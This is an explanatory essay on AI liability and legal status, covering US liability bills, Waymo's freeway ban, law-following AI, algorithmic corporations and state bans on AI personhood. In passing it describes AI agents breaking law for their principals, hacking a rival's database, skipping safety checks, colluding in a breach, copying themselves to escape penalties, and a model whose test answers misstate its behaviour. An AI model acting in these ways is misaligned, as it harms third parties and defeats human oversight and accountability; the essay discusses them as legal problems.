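Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

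The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that works on risks from advanced technology, also wants strict liability, but only for disasters. Its model bill, summarised in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), covers harm that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures 500, does $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. The harm can come from one event or build up over 12 months. Only the developers of very large general-purpose models would be liable, and they couldn't argue that a model "acted on its own".

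Applying the proposals to the same two cases makes the differences clearer.

| Proposal | Main test | Could the fish farm recover? | Could Hugging Face recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | A defective product or warning, often through lack of reasonable care | Only if a court found a defect | Possibly |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hacking that reasonable safeguards should have prevented | No | Yes, if OpenAI's safeguards were unreasonable |
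| CLAIM Act draft | Harm, even from a careful developer | Probably | Probably |
| Future of Life Institute bill | Catastrophic harm, even from a careful developer | No, the loss is too small | No, the loss is too small |

LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, suggested a compromise to senators. He told them to let victims of AI cyberattacks sue for their losses, but to reserve strict liability for attacks that cause death or serious physical injury. This would give Hugging Face a claim but would not change the fish farm's position.

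### Losses that nobody can pay

The Future of Life Institute defends its bill partly by arguing that a frontier AI failure could cause more damage than any victim, deployer or insurer can absorb. That possibility is also an objection to the bill, because such a failure could cost far more than the developer has.

Even a very large company can be judgment-proof in this way. A company with $50 billion in assets that risks causing $1 trillion of damage has reason to spend only about a twentieth as much on prevention as the risk would justify. If the disaster happens, most victims will get very little.

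Nuclear power raised a similar problem in the 1950s. Under American law, each reactor site now carries $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the reactor operators contribute to a pool of about $16 billion. In exchange, the law caps what they owe. AI developers could share losses this way, but insurers would first have to estimate the risk, which even the companies find hard. Anthropic, for example, warned investors in 2026 that AI agents create significant and unpredictable legal risks. Blycha and colleagues worry that if people have no practical way to manage or insure the risk, strict liability will discourage them from using agents at all.

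Gabriel Weil, the law professor who warned that nobody might be liable for an agent's crimes, has proposed a partial solution. If an accident shows that a developer was risking a larger, uninsurable one, courts could award extra damages. The company would then pay for some of that risk while it could still afford to. But juries would have to estimate the size of a disaster that didn't happen, and a disaster might occur without a smaller accident before it.

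### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of it, because people can remove its safeguards and run it on their own machines. The Future of Life Institute's bill would still make the developer strictly liable for five years after release, but only for catastrophic harm that was reasonably foreseeable. This would give developers a strong reason not to publish a model that could help someone make a weapon, but they might also stop publishing useful ones. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged governments not to ban models with published weights, arguing that they improve defences and make AI more transparent.

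The EU directive is more lenient and excludes free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A business that builds this software into its own product can still be liable for the product.

Many downloadable models come from abroad, where an American judgment may be hard to enforce. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to name someone in the United States to receive legal papers. If a developer is insolvent or outside the court's reach, the company that deployed its model could be liable in its place. A small firm that uses a free Chinese model could therefore have to pay for a defect it could not have found. It would have a right to recover the money from the developer, but that right would be of little use if the court couldn't reach the developer.

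### Chilled innovation

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that Hawley's plans would set back American AI and the economy. The AI LEAD Act's sponsors reply, in a summary published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, that the bill gives companies a reason to develop safe systems without preventing innovation.

Both could be right, because liability discourages some products and improves others. The developer of the pump agent withdraws it only because it does more damage than it is worth. But liability can also drive out worthwhile products when developers pay for the harm their products do but can't charge for all the good. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove most of its American manufacturers out of the market, although the vaccine protected far more people than it could have hurt. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, financed by a tax on each dose,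 that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault. A similar fund might suit an AI system that prevents many deaths and causes a few, but it would be harder to justify for one that writes advertisements.

### Developer or deployer

In an example from Brinsa, a customer service worker asks an agent to draft a reply to a complaint. The employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. If the agent discloses private information, the worker's request explains very little of what went wrong.

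After an accident, the developer and the deployer will each say that the other should have prevented it. Schneier would usually start with the deployer, since it chose to use the agent. The Future of Life Institute would exempt deployers because they can't test or repair the underlying model, and it would void contracts that make them reimburse the developer. Neither rule works for every accident. The deployer is the obvious party to restrict access to customer records, but only the developer can retrain a model that fails to follow instructions.

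Courts can at least spare the victim from this dispute by holding each company liable for the whole loss and letting them divide it afterwards. The AI LEAD Act allows this when both contributed to the harm. The victim still has to sue to show that they did, and someone whose address was leaked may not be able to afford a lawsuit.

### A traffic stop with no driver

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a car after seeing it make an illegal U-turn near a drink-driving checkpoint, and found nobody in the driver's seat. The car belonged to Waymo, Google's sister company, which runs driverless taxis. California's rules for moving violations assumed a human driver, so the officers could only contact the company.

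A California law passed in 2024 allows police, from July 2026, to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company that holds the car's permit. The company has to report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles rather than pay an ordinary fine, and the department can restrict or suspend the permit if it finds a safety problem.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by requiring each self-driving car to have an "authorised self-driving entity" before it is allowed on the road. This company, usually the car's manufacturer or software developer, answers for how the car drives itself. It must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. If the car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, the person in the driving seat is generally not guilty of the offence. Regulators can instead fine the company, order it to fix the problem or withdraw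 the car's authorisation. The government plans to bring the whole scheme into force in 2027.

Under an earlier British law, the insurer pays people injured in a crash caused by a self-driving car, then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't have to work out whether a sensor, a software update or a careless owner caused the crash, or wait while the companies argue about it.

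Regulators can also use a permit as a sanction, as California did in November 2026. Several Waymo cars had driven into a freeway section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported the same month, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo said there had been no injuries or collisions.

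The state didn't have to decide whether any car had been reckless or find the engineer who made the mistake. The ban applied at once to every car with the same software, and it cost Waymo money for as long as the problem lasted. It was also fairly narrow, because the cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo had a good reason to repair the fault quickly, but Carscoops reported on 30 November, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, that one of its two recent recalls still had no fix.

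A ban like this can also do harm. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. If that advantage holds on freeways, the ban put some passengers in more danger by moving them to cars with human drivers. But the figure comes from the company and doesn't show how safe its cars are near roadworks at freeway speed, so the state had some reason to be cautious.

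The regulator could act quickly because Waymo needed a permit, owned the fleet and controlled the software in every car. The person who ran the Rathbun agent needed no permit, so a regulator had none to withdraw.

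## Giving AI systems legal duties or legal personhood

When California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, it restricted the company but imposed no duty on the software that drives them. Some scholars think the law should also impose duties on AI systems themselves. The smallest change would give the systems legal duties but no rights. A larger one would let them run a new kind of company, and the largest would recognise them as legal persons.

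### Leaving AI systems as objects

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) report in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that the law treats AI systems as objects wherever it has settled their status. When an object causes harm, courts look for a responsible person, such as the maker of a faulty product or the owner of an animal. If they find no such person, they treat the harm as an "act of God".

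The legal category of object works well for things that people can predict and control. Alexander and colleagues fear that courts will have to stretch it so far to cover autonomous systems that rulings will start to contradict one another. Some of their examples don't involve harm. People may want to marry a companion robot, leave it money or set it free, and the law doesn't let anyone do these things with an object.

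Courts have so far found against Air Canada and Tesla without having to decide whether software could be a legal person. Gabriel Weil worries about a harder case, in which an agent does something that would be a crime if a human did it, but nobody is liable. Legislators could solve this by imposing strict liability while still treating the agent as an object, or by giving it legal duties that it could breach.

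### Duties without rights

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose making AI agents "legal actors". The law would treat an agent's actions as the agent's own and impose duties on it, but the agent would have no rights and so would not be a legal person. The law already does the reverse for babies, who have rights but no duties because they can't reason about what the law requires. AI agents can do this to some extent, so O'Keefe and colleagues think the law should require them to. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could tell that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, requiring it to do so would be reasonable.

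The main historical precedent is an ugly one, the slave codes, which imposed duties on people while denying them rights. O'Keefe and colleagues reject those codes as a model for anything and leave open whether some future AI systems might have interests that the law should protect.

A duty usually matters because somebody can sue or prosecute whoever breaks it. Suing an agent that owns nothing would achieve little, so this duty would have to work through the people around the agent. Developers would have to build agents that refuse illegal orders and don't use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The alternative is what O'Keefe and colleagues call an "AI henchman", a loyal agent that breaks the law whenever doing so helps its principal and it expects to get away with it.

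The duty would also help victims. Suppose a firm asks an agent to find new customers, and the agent breaks into a rival's database and copies its customer list. Today the rival would probably have to show that someone at the firm was careless or wanted the break-in. If the agent had its own duty not to break in, it would have committed a wrong, and legislators could make the firm liable for that wrong, as an employer is for an employee's. They could also make anyone who deploys a henchman strictly liable, or let people cancel contracts that a henchman tricked them into.

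O'Keefe and colleagues don't think penalties after an agent breaks the law are enough, especially when the agent works for a government. Officials often have immunity from lawsuits, and an agent has no career or liberty to lose if it follows an unlawful order. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore test how well agents follow the law, and require them to pass before a government could use them in sensitive roles. They are less sure about private firms, which might only have to disclose which laws their agents are instructed to follow and how reliably they do so.

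This proposal requires an agent to obey the law, but not to deserve blame or fear a penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol's honest answers to written dilemmas poorly predicted its behavior in programming tasks, and a test of legal questions could be just as misleading. A better test would give the agent ordinary work in which breaking the law is the quickest way to finish.

AI agents that obey the law too strictly could also cause problems. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, record several objections from a meeting of more than forty scholars. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits, and it would make some rules much harsher than legislators intended. Designers would have to decide whether an agent should follow a law's wording or its purpose, and their choice would apply on a huge scale. An agent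 might also learn that men commit more violent crimes than women, and so refuse a man's request that it would have granted to a woman. The original proposal partly allows for these problems, since it concentrates on basic criminal, constitutional and tort law and might let an agent take some legal risks.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, cites Spain's "entities without legal personality" as a precedent. Under Spanish tax law, for example, an inheritance that nobody has accepted yet can owe tax, so something can have a legal duty without being a legal person. But unlike an inheritance, an AI agent usually has no money to pay what it owes.

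### A company run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues want AI agents to have something to lose, so they propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. For example, someone could set up an A-corp to book lorries for small factories.

1. Nadia enters the A-corp in a public registry, which records that she owns it. It can now hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.
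2. She puts money into it and gives a secret digital key to an AI manager.
3. The manager starts other agents and gives each a digital certificate with limited powers. One can only read email, while another can book lorries for up to $2,000 each until the end of the month.
4. When an agent acts for the company, it presents its certificate. The other party's software checks this against the registry in a fraction of a second, much as a web browser checks that a site is genuine.
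5. Anything an agent does with a valid certificate counts as the company's act, and the company can't plead that a junior agent went too far. Anything done without a certificate doesn't count as the company's act at all.
6. If the company does wrong, a court can seize its assets, including the computing power its agents run on.

The registry would provide thin identity, since every certified act would lead back to Nadia. The more ambitious claim is that A-corps would also provide thick identity, by sorting agents into lasting units with stable goals. The argument runs roughly as follows:

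1. AI agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal.
2. If A-corps hold these resources, an agent that controls one risks losing everything by sharing control with an agent that has different goals.
3. It will therefore give wide powers only to agents that share its goals.
4. A-corps whose managers choose badly will run out of money and close.
5. The surviving A-corps will therefore behave like single agents with stable goals, and will take care to avoid penalties.

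In one of the paper's examples, one Claude has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and another has instructions to book one to Copenhagen. If the first holds the key, it might let the second find a taxi to the airport but not buy tickets. A court wouldn't have to decide whether the two Claudes were one agent or two, because the Claude with the key would have its own reasons to find out how far it could trust the other. This is the cleverest part of the proposal, because it avoids a question that investigators found very hard to answer after the Hugging Face breach.

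### A loss larger than the company's assets

Suppose Nadia's A-corp could save $80,000 a year by skipping safety checks on lorries that carry chemicals. This would create a 10 per cent chance each year of a crash that does $5 million of damage. The expected damage is $500,000 a year, so a company that could pay for all the damage would expect to lose far more than it saved by skipping the checks.

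But the A-corp has only $500,000, including the $80,000 it would save. Its expected loss from a crash is therefore $50,000, less than the saving. A manager that cared only about the company's resources would skip the checks, and would make them only if the company had more than $800,000 at stake. If the lorry crashed, the victims would share $500,000 and bear the other $4.5 million themselves.

The victims could also sue Nadia. A court might pierce the corporate veil if she had left too little money in the company, mixed its money with her own or used the company for fraud. She could also be liable for her own carelessness if she knew about the skipped checks. Otherwise she would lose only what she had invested.

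Arbel and colleagues favour this limit, though they would reconsider it if it worked badly in practice. They argue that making owners pay for harm they couldn't practicably have prevented doesn't deter anything, and that limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps. The first argument is incomplete because Nadia did control whether to run a business that had $500,000 in the bank and could do $5 million of damage. She might have chosen differently if she had risked losing her house.

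Legislators could require the A-corp to insure itself for the full $5 million, so that the victims would get their money. Insurance would also deter the A-corp from skipping checks if the insurer could detect this and raised the premium to match. That may be too hopeful, because O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues note that insurers seem to have done little to improve companies' cybersecurity.

Nadia could also take the company's money out as dividends and close the company, as Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote. Courts can reverse payments meant to cheat creditors, but probably not dividends she took in good faith years before a crash. This matters for deterrence as well as compensation, because an agent has little reason to protect money its owner may remove tomorrow. Arbel and colleagues suggest that a sensible owner would let the agents spend some of the money on their own goals, as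 a sort of salary. Many owners would find that hard to accept, and respondents in Gabriel Lima's survey were unwilling to let automated agents have assets.

### Whether agents would organise themselves

In the Hugging Face breach, some of the agents put their own tasks at risk to help the group. This gives some reason to doubt that AI agents would guard resources as closely as the argument predicts, but the breach wasn't a fair test, because the agents had no property to protect. Researchers could run a better test by giving groups of agents money they could lose to one another.

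Keys can also end up with the wrong agent, as the token did in the PocketOS case. If an A-corp's key leaked like this, the A-corp would presumably have to pay for whatever the finder did with it. That would help the victims, but it would penalize agents that had done nothing wrong, which is the problem thick identity was supposed to solve.

A more serious difficulty is that an agent can do harm without a certificate. An agent doesn't need the victim's permission to hack a computer, so it could break in without presenting its certificate, and the break-in would then not count as the company's act. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary use won't be enough. They want the law to require certificates for agents that take significant actions, and to penalise businesses that deal with agents lacking them. This would make stolen money harder to spend, but the victim still wouldn't know which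 A-corp, if any, the hacker worked for.

Competition won't necessarily remove the lawbreakers either. If Nadia's A-corp skips its checks every year and a crash would close it, it still has a 59 per cent chance of surviving for five years. If it survives, it will have saved $400,000 that a careful rival has spent, and it could use that money to undercut the rival. Competition favours lawful companies only if lawbreakers are caught often enough. Even when a company fails, the same AI model can run the next one.

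### Agents that won't be there for the penalty

Seizing assets deters an agent only if its goals extend beyond the seizure. An agent whose only goal is to book a lorry by Friday has no use for the company's money after that, and a lawsuit might take two years. A human employee on a one-week contract still expects to need money afterwards.

The argument for A-corps therefore works best for a manager with a long-running goal, such as keeping the business solvent for ten years. Nadia might prefer a series of short-lived managers because they cost less or are easier to control. Arbel and colleagues could reply that a company run this way would soon waste its money and fail, but it might do strangers considerable harm first.

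A faster penalty might help. A regulator could cut off an agent's computing power within minutes of an alarm, which would matter even to an agent with only days to finish its task. But the agent would have to know about the penalty before it acted, and deciding so quickly would leave little time to hear a defense.

Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation for sceptics in which language models adapt as the legal incentives change. It is useful evidence that models can respond to incentives, but it doesn't show that an agent making a delivery would stop to look up a law that nobody had mentioned.

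### A council that couldn't pay

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued against legal personhood for AI systems in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017). They accept that a state could grant it but think this would be unnecessary and dangerous. People could use artificial persons to escape liability, and artificial persons could violate human rights without anyone being able to hold them to account.

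The International Tin Council, an organisation of more than twenty governments, is an example of the first danger. It bought tin to support the price, ran out of money in 1985 and left huge debts. In 1989 Britain's highest court ruled that creditors couldn't make the member governments pay, because the council was a legal person separate from its members. The creditors later had to settle for part of what they were owed.

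Simon Chesterman raises a similar concern about a driverless car that is a legal person with no money. A-corps would partly address this concern because each would have a registered human owner. But a registry of owners would not have helped the Tin Council's creditors, who already knew who its members were and had trouble making them pay.

Law-following AI, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose it, avoids this danger because the agent's duties would add to those of the people who make and use it. The agent would have no assets, so those people could not use it to shield themselves from liability.

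### Choosing rights and duties one at a time

A legal person need not have every right that a human has. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies put together to solve practical problems. They see no need to settle whether an AI system is conscious before deciding that it can make contracts or pay damages. Their phrase "sanctionability without suffrage" means that a court could penalise a system that had no right to vote.

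Leibo and colleagues' main example is an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. Requiring every agent to have a human sponsor would not help if the sponsor was dead or hidden behind a chain of anonymous companies. Leibo and colleagues compare the agent to a ship. Shipowners are often far away or hard to identify, so maritime law lets a claimant sue the ship itself, and a court can have it seized and sold. Similarly, a court could take the agent's money or "arrest" its software.

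Alexander and colleagues interpret such lawsuits differently. Naming the wine as the defendant in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828) let the court decide who should have it, even if some people with a claim to it were unknown or absent. The court didn't hold the wine responsible for anything. On this view, the law on ships is about people's property and doesn't support the idea that an object can be a person.

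If they are right, courts could deal with the ownerless agent without making it a person, by seizing its money for the victims and having its servers switched off. Personhood would be more useful if people wanted the agent to keep trading, for example because hundreds of businesses relied on it to settle their disputes. The law could then let it make contracts and defend lawsuits, and require it to keep a deposit for damages.

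Leibo and colleagues compare such a deposit to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that slave owners let enslaved people trade with. The *peculium* also capped what the owner had to pay, so a modern version could leave victims without full compensation in the same way as Nadia's company.

An agent could also escape a penalty by copying itself and registering under a new name, much as dishonest directors close an indebted company and open another. Leibo and colleagues suggest tying each registration to a deposit that the agent would lose. A large deposit should discourage copying, but it would also keep out small, useful agents.

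### Recognising the system itself

In an A-corp, the company is the legal person, not the agents inside it. Alexander and colleagues call this kind of personhood "fictional", meaning that the law creates such a person and can abolish it. Human beings, by contrast, exist whether or not the law recognizes them, and have basic rights because they are human. Alexander and colleagues call official recognition as this second kind of person "legal identity".

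For humans, legal identity usually begins with the registration of a birth. Under international law and the laws of most states, it brings rights to life, fair legal procedures, and freedom from slavery. Alexander and colleagues think the law might one day have to treat some AI systems as persons, if they were advanced enough and it was clear where one system ended and the next began.

Legal identity would do little to make an AI system more accountable. It wouldn't give the system any money, memory or concern for its victims. It could also make an effective sanction much harder to use. A developer can currently withdraw a dangerous model and stop every copy it runs. If each copy had a right to life, stopping a million copies might require a separate hearing for each one.

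Copying would cause political problems as well as legal ones. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) points out that a company could create huge numbers of digital persons and, if each had a vote, gain enormous political power.

None of this would justify ignoring an AI system that could suffer. Babies deserve protection even though nobody can hold them accountable, and the same could be true of such a system. Its claim to protection would depend on what it could feel, not on whether it could pay damages or explain its actions.

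### Europe's electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with harm by robots, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register. The last option, a long-term one, was to make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

The resolution had no legal force, because only the Commission could propose the law. In April 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter calling legal personhood for robots inappropriate. The Commission never proposed such a law, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality. It recommended instead holding liable the people and companies that operate them, with strict liability and compulsory insurance for high-risk systems.

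In 2022 the Commission proposed a narrower directive on AI liability that would have made it easier to sue companies and people, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The new Product Liability Directive also treats AI systems as objects.

### American bans

According to AI Frontiers, four American states had prohibited AI personhood by September 2026: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Legislators in 12 states had introduced such bills since 2022.

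The early laws were mostly about animals and the environment. Idaho's law covers AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's definitions and shared a list of 11 things that can't be persons. Washington's bill lists AI alongside weather and astronomical objects.

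Tennessee's law specifically excludes AI systems from the legal definitions of "human being," "life," and "natural person," according to AI Law Wiki (2026). It passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2, and Governor Bill Lee signed it in April.

Some newer bills also try to settle whether AI systems are conscious. Ohio's bill would declare that they don't have "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, has argued that only humans bear the image of God, and told reporters that a donkey's ability to speak "does not make the donkey a human".

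Other supporters have a more practical aim. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* describes a worry that companies could use AI personhood to evade responsibility, and the sponsor of an Oklahoma bill wanted to stop them shifting "accidents onto the AI". The aim is reasonable, but a ban on personhood is an indirect way to achieve it. Air Canada's chatbot wasn't a legal person, yet the tribunal still had to deal with the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. California's law addresses the problem directly by prohibiting the excuse that an AI system acted alone.

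The bans make little immediate difference, since AI systems have no rights to lose. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood later. The Regulatory Review objects that none of the laws or bills expires or requires a scientific review, and suggests requiring legislators to reconsider them after ten years. This seems a sensible compromise, because a state could keep its ban as long as legislators still thought it justified.

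The wording also determines which of the other proposals a state could adopt. A ban on personhood alone would probably leave room for law-following AI, because the legal actors O'Keefe and colleagues describe are not persons. Wisconsin's bill would have been more restrictive, barring AI systems from holding any legal rights or responsibilities.

The bans don't address whether AI agents can run a company that is itself a legal person, as AI Frontiers points out. Tennessee has ruled out personhood for AI agents, but it already recognises organisations that govern themselves partly through algorithms, so someone like Nadia might be able to set up something close to an A-corp there.
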